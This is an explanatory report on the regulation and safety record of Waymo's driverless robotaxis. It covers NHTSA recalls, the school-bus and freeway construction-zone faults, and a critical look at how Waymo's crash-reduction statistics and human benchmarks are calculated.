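States decide who may drive on their roads, so California, which had issued Waymo's permits, could take it off the state's freeways. At the federal level, NHTSA polices defects in vehicles and their equipment, including driving software. It does not license robotaxis or approve their software before launch, so it mostly acts after something has gone wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, investigates particular crashes and dangerous incidents, determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot force companies to adopt them.

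### How a defect case proceeds

Most cases start with a crash report. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving within five days, and many minor ones the following month. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a five-day report from May about a driverless Waymo that needed a tow after a freeway crash. The five-day report lists the weather, injuries, airbags, software version and whether the car was within its operational design domain.

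The order covers only crashes, so it does not require Waymo to report when one of its cars illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA learned of the first such case from the news.

If a report or a news story suggests a defect, NHTSA can open a preliminary evaluation and send the company an information request. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), about school buses, contained twelve requests. The agency asked how often each Waymo vehicle had met a stopped school bus, what part remote assistance had played, and what software changes Waymo planned for the next 120 days, and it demanded video of each incident. A company that fails to answer fully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

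The next step is usually a recall, which the company files itself, although NHTSA can order one. A recall does not necessarily take the cars off the road. Waymo owns all the cars its recalls have covered, so it can install new software without writing to owners or waiting for them to visit a dealer. Where the filing form asks which federal safety standard the vehicle violates, Waymo has left the space blank or marked it "not reported", since no federal standard covers how software should drive.

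NHTSA then reviews the filing. After Waymo's flood recall, NHTSA told the company that it had not described a final remedy and had to submit an amended report. If the problem continues after a fix, NHTSA can open a recall query to check whether the fix was adequate. A query can lead to a new or wider recall.

### Six recalls in eighteen months

Waymo filed at least six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026.

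| Filed | Cars | Behavior | Trigger | Remedy | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | 16 collisions and an NHTSA evaluation | New software on every car by 26 December 2024 | Not as far as is known |
| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on while a school bus still had its stop signals out | Violations in Atlanta and Austin, and an NHTSA evaluation | New software on every car by 17 November 2025 | Yes |
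| 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | One empty car on 20 April | Limits on where and when cars drive, with no final remedy known | Yes, in May |
| 12 June 2026 | 3,871 | Driving at speed in freeway construction zones | 13 entries in April and May | New software on every car by 29 June | Yes, in the autumn |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes and continuing to drive | 11 incidents from 1 October to 9 November | No freeway driving until Waymo has a fix | Not while the cars stay off freeways |
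| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Moving off again after stopping for a police officer's signal | No public account found | Software released on 17 September | Not as far as is known |

The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites one report that the November recalls covered 3,871 cars, but that is the June figure and probably a mistake. Rivers reports 4,488, which appears to be Waymo's whole driverless fleet.

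According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo had finished updating its fleet more than four months before it filed the recall over gates, and its Safety Board chose a recall "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". Nobody was hurt in the 16 collisions.

Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the flood recall began after one of its cars, on a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep and continued at reduced speed. On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. A month later, another Waymo got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta, so the restrictions had not covered every dangerous road. No filing with a final remedy had been found by early December.

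Waymo has had the most trouble with freeway construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company described six occasions in April when its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars identified and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, said the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", according to The Washington Times (2026).

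Waymo concluded that the software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The June update changed those priorities and made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. But Rivers reports from the recall documents that its cars had eight more closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November, and three more on 9 November. When the last three happened, four days after the Burlingame incidents and two days before California's order, Waymo was still driving on freeways despite having good reason to doubt the fix.

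### The school-bus recall from start to finish

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. The evaluation was based on only one incident, but Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA judged it very likely that there had been others (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

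Austin's school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report. In one Austin case, a Waymo car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo traced the problem to a routine update. Its cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Software dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A Waymo waiting for a school bus could now conclude that it was in the bus's way and should move. Waymo gives this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), along with the dates of its response:

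- In October, its engineers found the cause and began developing a fix.
- On 30 October, its Field Safety Committee decided to release the fix outside the normal schedule.
- From 5 to 17 November, it installed the fix on all 3,067 cars.
- On 2 December, its Safety Board decided on a recall, after reviewing data on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

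The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. Waymo agreed to file a recall but not to suspend service, because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

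CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reported that the district disagreed, saying violations had continued after the updates, with five in November and another on 1 December. Some of the November violations may have involved cars still waiting for the fix, but the December one could not have if Waymo's dates are right.

The best-documented failure came on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms.

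The November fix could not have prevented this because it corrected a different fault. The car stopped properly, but a worker then gave it a wrong answer. The worker was in the United States, so the case does little to support the concern about overseas staff. The NTSB found that six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers. Waymo could fairly argue that people are bad at this too, although one of the five was following the Waymo and might have kept waiting if the Waymo had.

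NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars on 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished installing the fix. It had found that most of the school bus incidents in its earlier evaluation happened after the fix. The query replaces that evaluation, and NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing.

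Without the incident totals, it's hard to tell how badly the fix failed. Waymo's cars drove with the original fault for about two months, while the period after the fix was much longer and the fleet was growing. If Waymo had 20 incidents in those two months and 25 in the next six, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by more than half. That would still be a poor result for a fix Waymo had called sufficient.

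Waymo told reporters it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a citation depends on a camera or a witness catching the violation. The query probably concerns only fifth-generation cars, since the original recall did. Among the four new cities, it would then be most relevant to Tampa, where the public rides in fifth-generation Jaguars. It is not publicly known whether the Ojai has similar trouble with school buses.

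### The child in Santa Monica and other open cases

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, as other children were arriving. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Waymo reported the crash to the agency the same day and filed its formal crash report on 28 January, when NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation.

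Waymo argued that its car had done better than a person would have. According to Education Week (2026), the company's model predicted that a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit the child at about 14 mph, faster than the Waymo did.

The model may be accurate about braking, where software has an advantage. NHTSA is also asking whether the car was cautious enough before the child appeared, given the crossing guard, the double-parked vehicles and the other children nearby. A careful driver might already have been going more slowly, and Waymo's comparison, at least as the company described it, does not account for that.

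The NTSB is also investigating the Santa Monica crash. Neither agency had published a conclusion by early December. The NTSB's Austin investigation is still open. The agency intends to issue safety recommendations, but has published only preliminary findings and has not determined a probable cause.

NHTSA's July warning about emergency scenes is separate from these cases, and it is not known to have led to a formal investigation by early December.

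### What the monthly crash counts show

Companies reported about 120 crashes a month involving automated driving systems in early 2026, up 41% from about 85 a month in 2025. The increase is not evidence that the cars were getting worse.

The counts cover every company and don't account for miles driven. If mileage also grew by 41%, the crash rate stayed the same. Waymo's recalls show that it had 1,212 driverless cars at the end of 2024, 3,067 in November 2025 and 3,791 in April 2026. Assuming steady growth between those dates, Waymo had about 60% more cars on average in early 2026 than in 2025. By this rough estimate, reports per car probably fell.

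Many reported crashes also have little to do with how the Waymo was driving. In one from Austin, a pickup truck moved forward and hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in front of it, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Another Austin report in the same collection only corrects the type of automation listed in an earlier one, so counting reports rather than crashes would count that collision twice. NHTSA also changed its reporting thresholds in June 2025, so the counts for the two years do not cover exactly the same kinds of crashes.

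The crash counts help identify individual crashes worth investigating, and a sudden jump at one company would be a reason to look closer. But they would have been little help in finding the faults behind most of Waymo's recent recalls. Those faults included passing school buses and entering closed lanes, which are dangerous, but Waymo reported no collisions from either.

### Quick correction or hasty expansion

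Waymo presents its recalls as a sign of high standards. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said of the school-bus recall that holding such standards "means recognizing when our behavior should be better", according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. The company can also point to how quickly it updated its cars: 3,067 in 12 days in November 2025 and 3,871 in 13 days in June 2026. An ordinary carmaker may wait months for owners to bring their cars in.

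The number of recalls is a poor measure of safety, because a company that recalls its cars readily may be safer than one that resists recalls.

Waymo installed new software quickly, but in three of the first four recalls the behavior returned in some form. Updating the whole fleet at once can also spread mistakes quickly. The school-bus fault came from an update, and the first known incident followed within about a week of the update's wide release.

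The opposing view is that Waymo is expanding before it has tested its cars enough. Some faults are too rare for testing to catch. If a fault appears once in five million miles, a city test of 360,000 miles, like the Denver example earlier, has about a 7% chance of revealing it. A fleet driving two million miles a week would encounter it every two or three weeks. Hogan similarly argues that driving is partly a social activity and that Waymo will have to solve unusual situations as they arise, "recall by recall".

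Freeway construction zones are common, road agencies plan many of them in advance, and Waymo can build one on a closed course, so that excuse doesn't fit them well. Five cars drove into such zones in Phoenix in one day, and the problem continued after a change in operations in the spring and a software fix in June. This is the strongest evidence that Waymo expanded faster than its testing justified.

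The evidence is weaker for the four new cities because Waymo offered no public freeway rides there. Still, it launched service in all four without a known final remedy for floods, and Tampa gets heavy rain and hurricanes. The school-bus problem was also unresolved at the time.

Waymo can change its fleet very quickly, but its record of checking whether the changes work is much weaker. It would be sensible to delay the next expansion on the affected type of road until the fix has worked in a set number of real encounters, such as 1,000 freeway closures. Waymo may have internal targets like this, but it has not published any for its recalls.

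NHTSA's own check is slow. It opened the school-bus query eleven months after the recall, and Waymo served nine more cities in the meantime.

### Federal law in 2026

As of early December 2026, there was no known new federal law or binding rule on how robotaxis must drive. NHTSA had not yet set any of the national performance standards it was working on in July. H.R. 10033, the emergency-services bill that San Diego's council backed, was not known to have become law.

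A performance standard would matter for recalls because NHTSA currently has to treat bad driving as a defect and argue case by case that it poses an unreasonable risk. If a standard required a car to remain stopped for a school bus in a defined set of tests, NHTSA could order a recall when the car failed them. It could also rerun the tests after a software fix, rather than waiting for school districts to send in more videos.

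## How Waymo's safety record is measured

Waymo usually responds to criticism about recalls or blocked ambulances by citing its crash rate. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) estimated that over 220.6 million miles through March, its driverless cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo raised the estimate to 95% in its next release, which covered 271.3 million miles through June.

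### How Waymo arrives at 94%

Waymo first works out how often its cars crash:

crash rate = crashes ÷ millions of miles driven

It then compares that rate with the human benchmark, the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's rate ÷ human benchmark)

The 94% reduction is based on very few crashes. In the March data, Waymo reported 47 fewer serious crashes than expected from human drivers, which implies about 50 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. By June, Waymo had driven another 50 million miles without adding a serious crash to its count. The expected number rose to about 58, so the reduction rose to 95% (1 − 3/58).

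Waymo had three such crashes, but by chance it could have had one or six. The company shows this uncertainty with error bars on its charts, which mark 95% confidence intervals. It calculates them with an exact Poisson method, which assumes that crashes happen independently at a steady average rate. For three crashes, the interval for the true average over that distance is 0.6 to 8.8, so the real reduction could be between 85% and 99%. Even 85% would be a very large improvement on human driving, but the differences between 95%, 94% and the 92% that Hawkins (2026) reported when Waymo passed 170 million miles are not meaningful.

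San Francisco also strongly affects the result. It accounts for 30% of the miles but about 33 of the 58 expected serious crashes, because Waymo's benchmark crash rate for human drivers there is almost four times the rate for Phoenix.

### What counts as a crash

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA. In 41% of its collisions with other vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour. Human drivers rarely report such minor collisions, so Waymo bases its main comparisons on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags.

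| Outcome | What counts | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Rate per million miles, Waymo and human | Reduction and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | Police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 and 0.21 | 95% (85 to 99%) |
| Any injury reported | Anyone reported an injury, however minor | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 and 3.77 | 82% (79 to 85%) |
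| Airbag in any vehicle | An airbag went off in any vehicle in the crash | 80 | 437 | 0.29 and 1.61 | 82% (77 to 85%) |
| Airbag in the Waymo | An airbag went off in the Waymo itself | 13 | 286 | 0.05 and 1.06 | 95% (92 to 98%) |

The rates and percentages come from Waymo. The crash counts are calculated from them, and the intervals are calculated from the counts, assuming the human benchmark is exact.

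An injury counts whether the person was in the Waymo, in another vehicle or on foot. Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians (93 expected), 9 that injured cyclists (65 expected) and 8 that injured motorcyclists (43 expected).

Waymo's serious-injury count could miss crashes that would be counted for human drivers. Waymo requests the police report only if its own report to NHTSA listed the injury as serious or fatal, and it counts the crash only if the police agreed. A human driver's crash is counted on the police rating alone. If Waymo first reported an injury as moderate and the police rated it incapacitating, the crash would be missing from Waymo's total. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the count is so low that three missing crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%. Waymo also marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time.

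### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It then limits the data to passenger vehicles on streets other than freeways.

Next, Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they drive a quarter of their miles downtown, their average is 3. But if Waymo drives three-quarters of its miles downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2, which is 5. Waymo makes this adjustment for small map areas across each city. Quartz (2026) described the comparison as being with people "traveling identical routes", which overstates how closely Waymo can match human driving to its own.

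Waymo also corrects for crashes that are never reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the any-injury benchmark to include them. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. Underreporting may also differ between cities, which a national estimate cannot show. Waymo makes no such correction for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, so those comparisons probably understate its reductions slightly.

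The last step is to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A Waymo that drives 100 miles and then hits someone has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as bad if compared with one crash in 200 miles. Nationally, human drivers have 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, and the second figure is the right comparison for Waymo's rate.

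### What other studies have found

Waymo's staff have published this method in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Kusano and colleagues first used it on 7.1 million miles in 2024 and then on 56.7 million in 2025. In the second paper, they sorted the crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes. That pattern continued in the June 2026 data, with 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected.

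The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a different measure, liability insurance claims. Insurers pay these claims when their customer is legally responsible, so claims reflect fault better than crash counts do. Di Lillo and colleagues compared Waymo's claims with those of human drivers from the same zip codes. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, while human drivers would have had roughly 75 and 25.

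The most important outside check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read written accounts of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. For example, they counted any crash that set off an airbag, but not one where somebody complained of pain and then left. They judged 22% of 736 crashes across several companies to be reportable to police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

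That left 64 crashes in almost 50 million driverless Waymo miles, compared with 900,509 in about 222 billion miles driven by humans, Collision Repair Mag reported. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, making Waymo's rate 68% lower.

| Study | Waymo miles | What it compared | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Injury crashes and police-reported crashes | 80% and 55% lower |
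| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Crashes by type | 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections |
| Di Lillo and colleagues, first study | 3.8 million | Insurance claims for property damage and injury | 76% fewer, and no injury claims |
| Di Lillo and colleagues, second study | 25.3 million | Insurance claims for property damage and injury | 88% and 92% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | About 50 million | Crashes a reasonable person would report | 68% lower, and 81% lower for injury crashes |

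IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the average human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is very unreliable because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance over which human drivers would average about two crashes.

San Francisco is more puzzling, because Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes there, 90%. The two figures measure different things, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting could explain IIHS's result. If San Francisco's drivers rarely report minor crashes, the human crash rate would appear too low. IIHS also used regional mileage figures, while Waymo weights its benchmark toward the busy streets where its cars drive most. The true figure for minor crashes may lie between the two, but IIHS also found a large reduction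 in injury crashes across the four cities.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Jang used a language model to classify 828 driverless and supervised crashes from 2021 to 2024, then compared the driverless ones, most of them Waymo's, with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. The share of driverless crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. For crashes in which a car turned across another's path, it was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was about an eighth as likely to be the striking vehicle as the struck one, whereas human drivers were equally likely to be either.

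This method cannot show that driverless cars crash less often, since a fleet with many more crashes could have the same mix of crash types. But the mix fits Waymo's claims that its cars rarely run off the road, turn into oncoming traffic or hit the car in front.

### Why deaths prove little so far

A person choosing between a Waymo and a human driver might care most about the risk of being killed, but Waymo has not driven far enough to measure this well. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts the US death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At 1.25, the middle of *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026)'s range, human drivers covering Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be expected to have

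λ = 2.713 × 1.25 = 3.4 deaths

The Poisson formula gives the chance of seeing exactly k deaths when the average is λ:

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) ÷ k!

| Deaths over 271.3 million miles | Chance if Waymo were exactly as dangerous as human drivers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 1 or fewer | 15% |
| 2 or fewer | 34% |
| 3 or fewer | 56% |

A fleet no safer than human drivers would have one death or none about 15% of the time. Zero deaths would be fairly good evidence that Waymo is safer, but two or three would be no evidence either way.

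The expected number is a rough estimate. The national rate includes rural roads and highways, where crashes happen at higher speeds, so it may be too high for city streets. But it also counts each death once, even if several vehicles were in the crash. Any death in a crash involving a Waymo would count toward Waymo's total, so by the same measure a fleet of average drivers would be involved in somewhat more than 3.4 deaths.

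No complete count of deaths in Waymo crashes had been found by early December. The serious-injury category includes deaths, so Waymo's June data contain at most three fatal crashes, unless police reports for some fatal crashes are still pending. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, saying it has not driven enough miles for one.

Waymo's crash count needs careful reading because it includes crashes regardless of fault. In August 2026, a man died in Dallas after a car hit him on Maple Avenue and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Under Waymo's rules, this would count as a fatal Waymo crash because he hit the Waymo. It is missing from the June data because it happened later, in a city that Waymo had not yet included.

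Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how accurate the simulator is and leave out any new kind of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause.

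### Objections to the comparison

Waymo has an interest in the result, and its staff chose the method, wrote the crash reports and supplied the mileage. But federal rules require the reports, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. IIHS reached a similar conclusion with its own method, although it also relied on Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

The wording of the companies' accounts may also matter. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but when Jang used a language model to assess the operators' accounts, its results matched in only 7. This is a good reason to trust recorded facts such as airbag deployment more than written descriptions, though it does not mean the accounts were false. Other robotaxi companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can check Waymo much better than its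 rivals.

Analysts cited by Quartz pointed out that Waymo drives only on city roads it has mapped in advance. However, city streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs, and the location adjustment accounts for much of the difference between neighborhoods. Waymo does not adjust for time of day or fully for weather. Its cars stay parked during some storms, while the human benchmark includes people who drive through them. On the other hand, crash rates are higher late at night, when a taxi service may do a larger share of its driving than ordinary motorists do. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

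Leaving out freeways is fair because Waymo excludes them for both its own cars and human drivers. However, the 94% figure does not apply to all driving. Freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The figure does not measure how safely Waymo drives on freeways, where California found its cars to be a hazard.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which probably makes its cars look worse. Of its 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions with another vehicle, only 48% below the benchmark. The other driver probably hit the Waymo in most of these, since Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles also rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they did human drivers, so if Waymos cause some of these crashes by braking abruptly, the effect is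 too small to outweigh the benefits of Waymo's driving.

Empty cars are a more serious complication, because nobody inside can get hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car, and that this explained about 42% of the gap in how often human and driverless crashes caused injuries. In Jang's sample, 44% of driverless crashes with a passenger caused an injury, compared with 28% of all driverless crashes. If Waymo's injury crashes rose in the same proportion, it would have had about 285 rather than 183, and the reduction would be 72% instead of 82%. This estimate is rough because trips with passengers differ from empty ones in their routes and hours. Waymo makes the strong counterargument that its airbag figures do not depend on passengers and show a similar reduction.

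The average driver may also be too easy a standard. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and Streetsblog USA called the human bar "way too low" in a headline. Di Lillo and colleagues also compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, a harder benchmark because newer cars usually have better safety features. The reductions barely changed, at 86% for property-damage claims and 90% for injury claims.

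Professional drivers would be another useful comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis in San Francisco with human Uber drivers and reported a lower crash rate for Waymo than for the human drivers, but a much higher one for its competitor Cruise. That comparison included only about a million Waymo miles. Waymo says no public data would allow a broader comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

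The average driver is the right benchmark for estimating how the number of injuries in a city changes when Waymos replace ordinary traffic, but not for a sober, careful person deciding whether to take a Waymo or drive. If such a person had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's advantage would be about 64% rather than 82%.

Hawkins reported that some safety advocates considered the data incomplete. Blocked roads and delayed ambulances rarely show up in crash statistics, and a Waymo can illegally pass a school bus or enter a closed lane without hitting anything. Waymo responds that it counts crashes in which someone runs into one of its stopped cars. But it leaves out crashes that involved no contact with the Waymo, because police data leave them out too. If a driver swerved around a stopped Waymo and hit a cyclist, the crash would not count. The crash rate is still the best single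 measure of harm, but it can't replace records of blocked emergency vehicles and broken traffic laws.

### Whether the record carries over to the new cities

The 271.3 million miles come from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo leaves out a city until it has enough miles there for a comparison, as it did at first with Atlanta (Waymo, 2025). As of the June release, it had published no comparison for Denver, San Diego, Las Vegas or Tampa. The data in that release ended two months before the public could ride in any of those four cities.

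Atlanta, the newest of the five cities, is the best evidence that Waymo's safety record can carry over to new cities. Waymo had about 7 injury crashes in 8.6 million miles there, compared with 55 expected for human drivers, a reduction of 87% (interval roughly 74 to 95%). Waymo also reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but this is much weaker evidence because human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over that distance, and none about 15% of the time.

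The percentage reduction in one city is a poor guide to the reduction in a new one, because it depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's own rate of injury crashes varies fairly little among the five cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark varies from 1.95 to 6.71. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because the human rates differ. If Denver's human rate were 2 per million miles, Waymo could drive as well there as it does elsewhere and still show a reduction of only about 66%.

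The change of vehicle is a larger source of uncertainty. Waymo combines data from all its software and hardware versions because splitting it would leave too few crashes to analyze. Nearly all the miles must come from fifth-generation cars. Even if 300 sixth-generation Ojais had each driven 150 miles a day from April through June, they would have covered about 4 million miles, or 1.5% of the total. The sixth-generation system has fewer cameras and is installed on a different vehicle, so Waymo's main evidence that the system is safe is its own internal review.

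| City | Public vehicle | Closest match in the existing record | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa | Jaguar, fifth generation | Same vehicle, and several cities with rain | Hurricanes and frequent flooding |
| San Diego | Ojai, sixth generation | Los Angeles | Few measured miles in the Ojai |
| Las Vegas | Mostly Ojai, sixth generation | Phoenix | Few measured miles in the Ojai |
| Denver | Ojai, sixth generation | Austin or Phoenix, in dry weather | Few measured miles in the Ojai, and no snow in the record |

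The comparison is hardest to apply to Denver. Waymo acknowledges that its five measured cities get no appreciable snow, so neither its own data nor the benchmark covers driving in snow. The 94% figure therefore does not show how safely an Ojai drives in a Denver winter.

In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) tried to predict crash rates in new cities for insurers. The model used 648 Waymo crashes, including minor ones, from four cities, and gave the most weight to the cities whose streets were most similar to the new city's. For Denver, it predicted 0.98 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 3.94.

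The middle figure is hard to believe, because Waymo's rates in the four cities ranged from 2.9 to 10.2. Jang's model multiplies the crash rate by about six for the main fifth-generation software, and the Denver forecast appears to omit this multiplier. The width of the interval is more useful. Even with data from 648 crashes, the upper end was about 19 times the lower end. Jang also found that a single rate for all four cities predicted poorly for a city left out of the calculation.

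### How many miles a new city needs

If Waymo has no serious-injury crashes in a new city, the question is how far it must drive before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. At a human rate of h crashes per million miles, the chance of having none in M million miles is e^(−hM). Waymo's 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the distance needed is

M = ln(40) ÷ h = 3.69 ÷ h

At the five-city human average of 0.21, that comes to about 18 million miles. A single serious crash would raise the requirement considerably.

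| Serious crashes Waymo has had | Miles needed at Phoenix's human rate (0.10) | At the five-city average (0.21) | At San Francisco's human rate (0.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 million | 18 million | 9 million |
| 1 | 56 million | 27 million | 14 million |
| 2 | 72 million | 34 million | 19 million |

Waymo's fleet averaged roughly 150 miles per car per day in mid-2026. At that pace, two dozen vans in Denver would need more than 13 years to drive 18 million miles, while 300 vans would need about 13 months. Waymo will change the software many times in 13 years, so the smaller fleet could never drive enough miles to assess the safety of any one version.

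Counting injury crashes of any severity would produce a result much sooner. Over 2 million miles, human drivers at the five-city average would have seven or eight such crashes, and Waymo at its usual rate would have one or two. Two or fewer would be enough to distinguish Waymo's rate from the human rate, and Waymo would have about an 85% chance of having that few. Two dozen vans could drive 2 million miles in 18 months.

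Waymo could test the Ojai even sooner by combining its miles in Denver, San Diego and Las Vegas with those it drives in the older cities. If Waymo published the sixth generation's crashes and mileage separately, outsiders could do this calculation too. The combined figures would show whether the new vehicle drives about as safely as the Jaguars on which the record is based, but not how safely it drives in Denver's snow.

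## The safety debate in Tampa

Waymo's national safety record should apply better to Tampa than to the other new cities, because the public there rides in Jaguars, the cars behind most of that record. There has been much less debate about Waymo in Tampa than in San Diego. No council vote or public hearing on the service was known as of early December 2026, and there is little evidence of organized opposition.

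### Supporters and doubters

When Waymo announced on 20 November 2025 that it would bring a fleet of Jaguars to Tampa within days, Mayor Jane Castor backed the plan and predicted that the cars would expand transportation options "while reducing crashes and congestion". Irv Slosberg, who campaigns for road safety through the group Dori Saves Lives, also welcomed them. City officials said Waymo was coming "at no cost to the city", according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay. Even if the city spends nothing directly, police officers and firefighters still have to spend time on training and on any car that gets stuck.

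Waymo's Jaguars were mapping Tampa's roads by 16 December, according to FOX 13's *Waymo rolls out driverless cars on Tampa streets* (2025). The cars presumably had people at the wheel, despite the headline. City Council chairman Alan Clendenin told the station that he had ridden in a Waymo in Los Angeles and that it offered a glimpse of Tampa's future.

These dates also show that Waymo arrived in Tampa months before the May sighting that CleanTechnica reported. On 12 August, Gomez (2026) wrote in *Driverless cars have touched down in Tampa. Here’s what to know* that Alphabet employees were taking driverless rides. Waymo therefore began driverless operation in Tampa roughly seven to nine months after arriving, slightly faster than in Denver.

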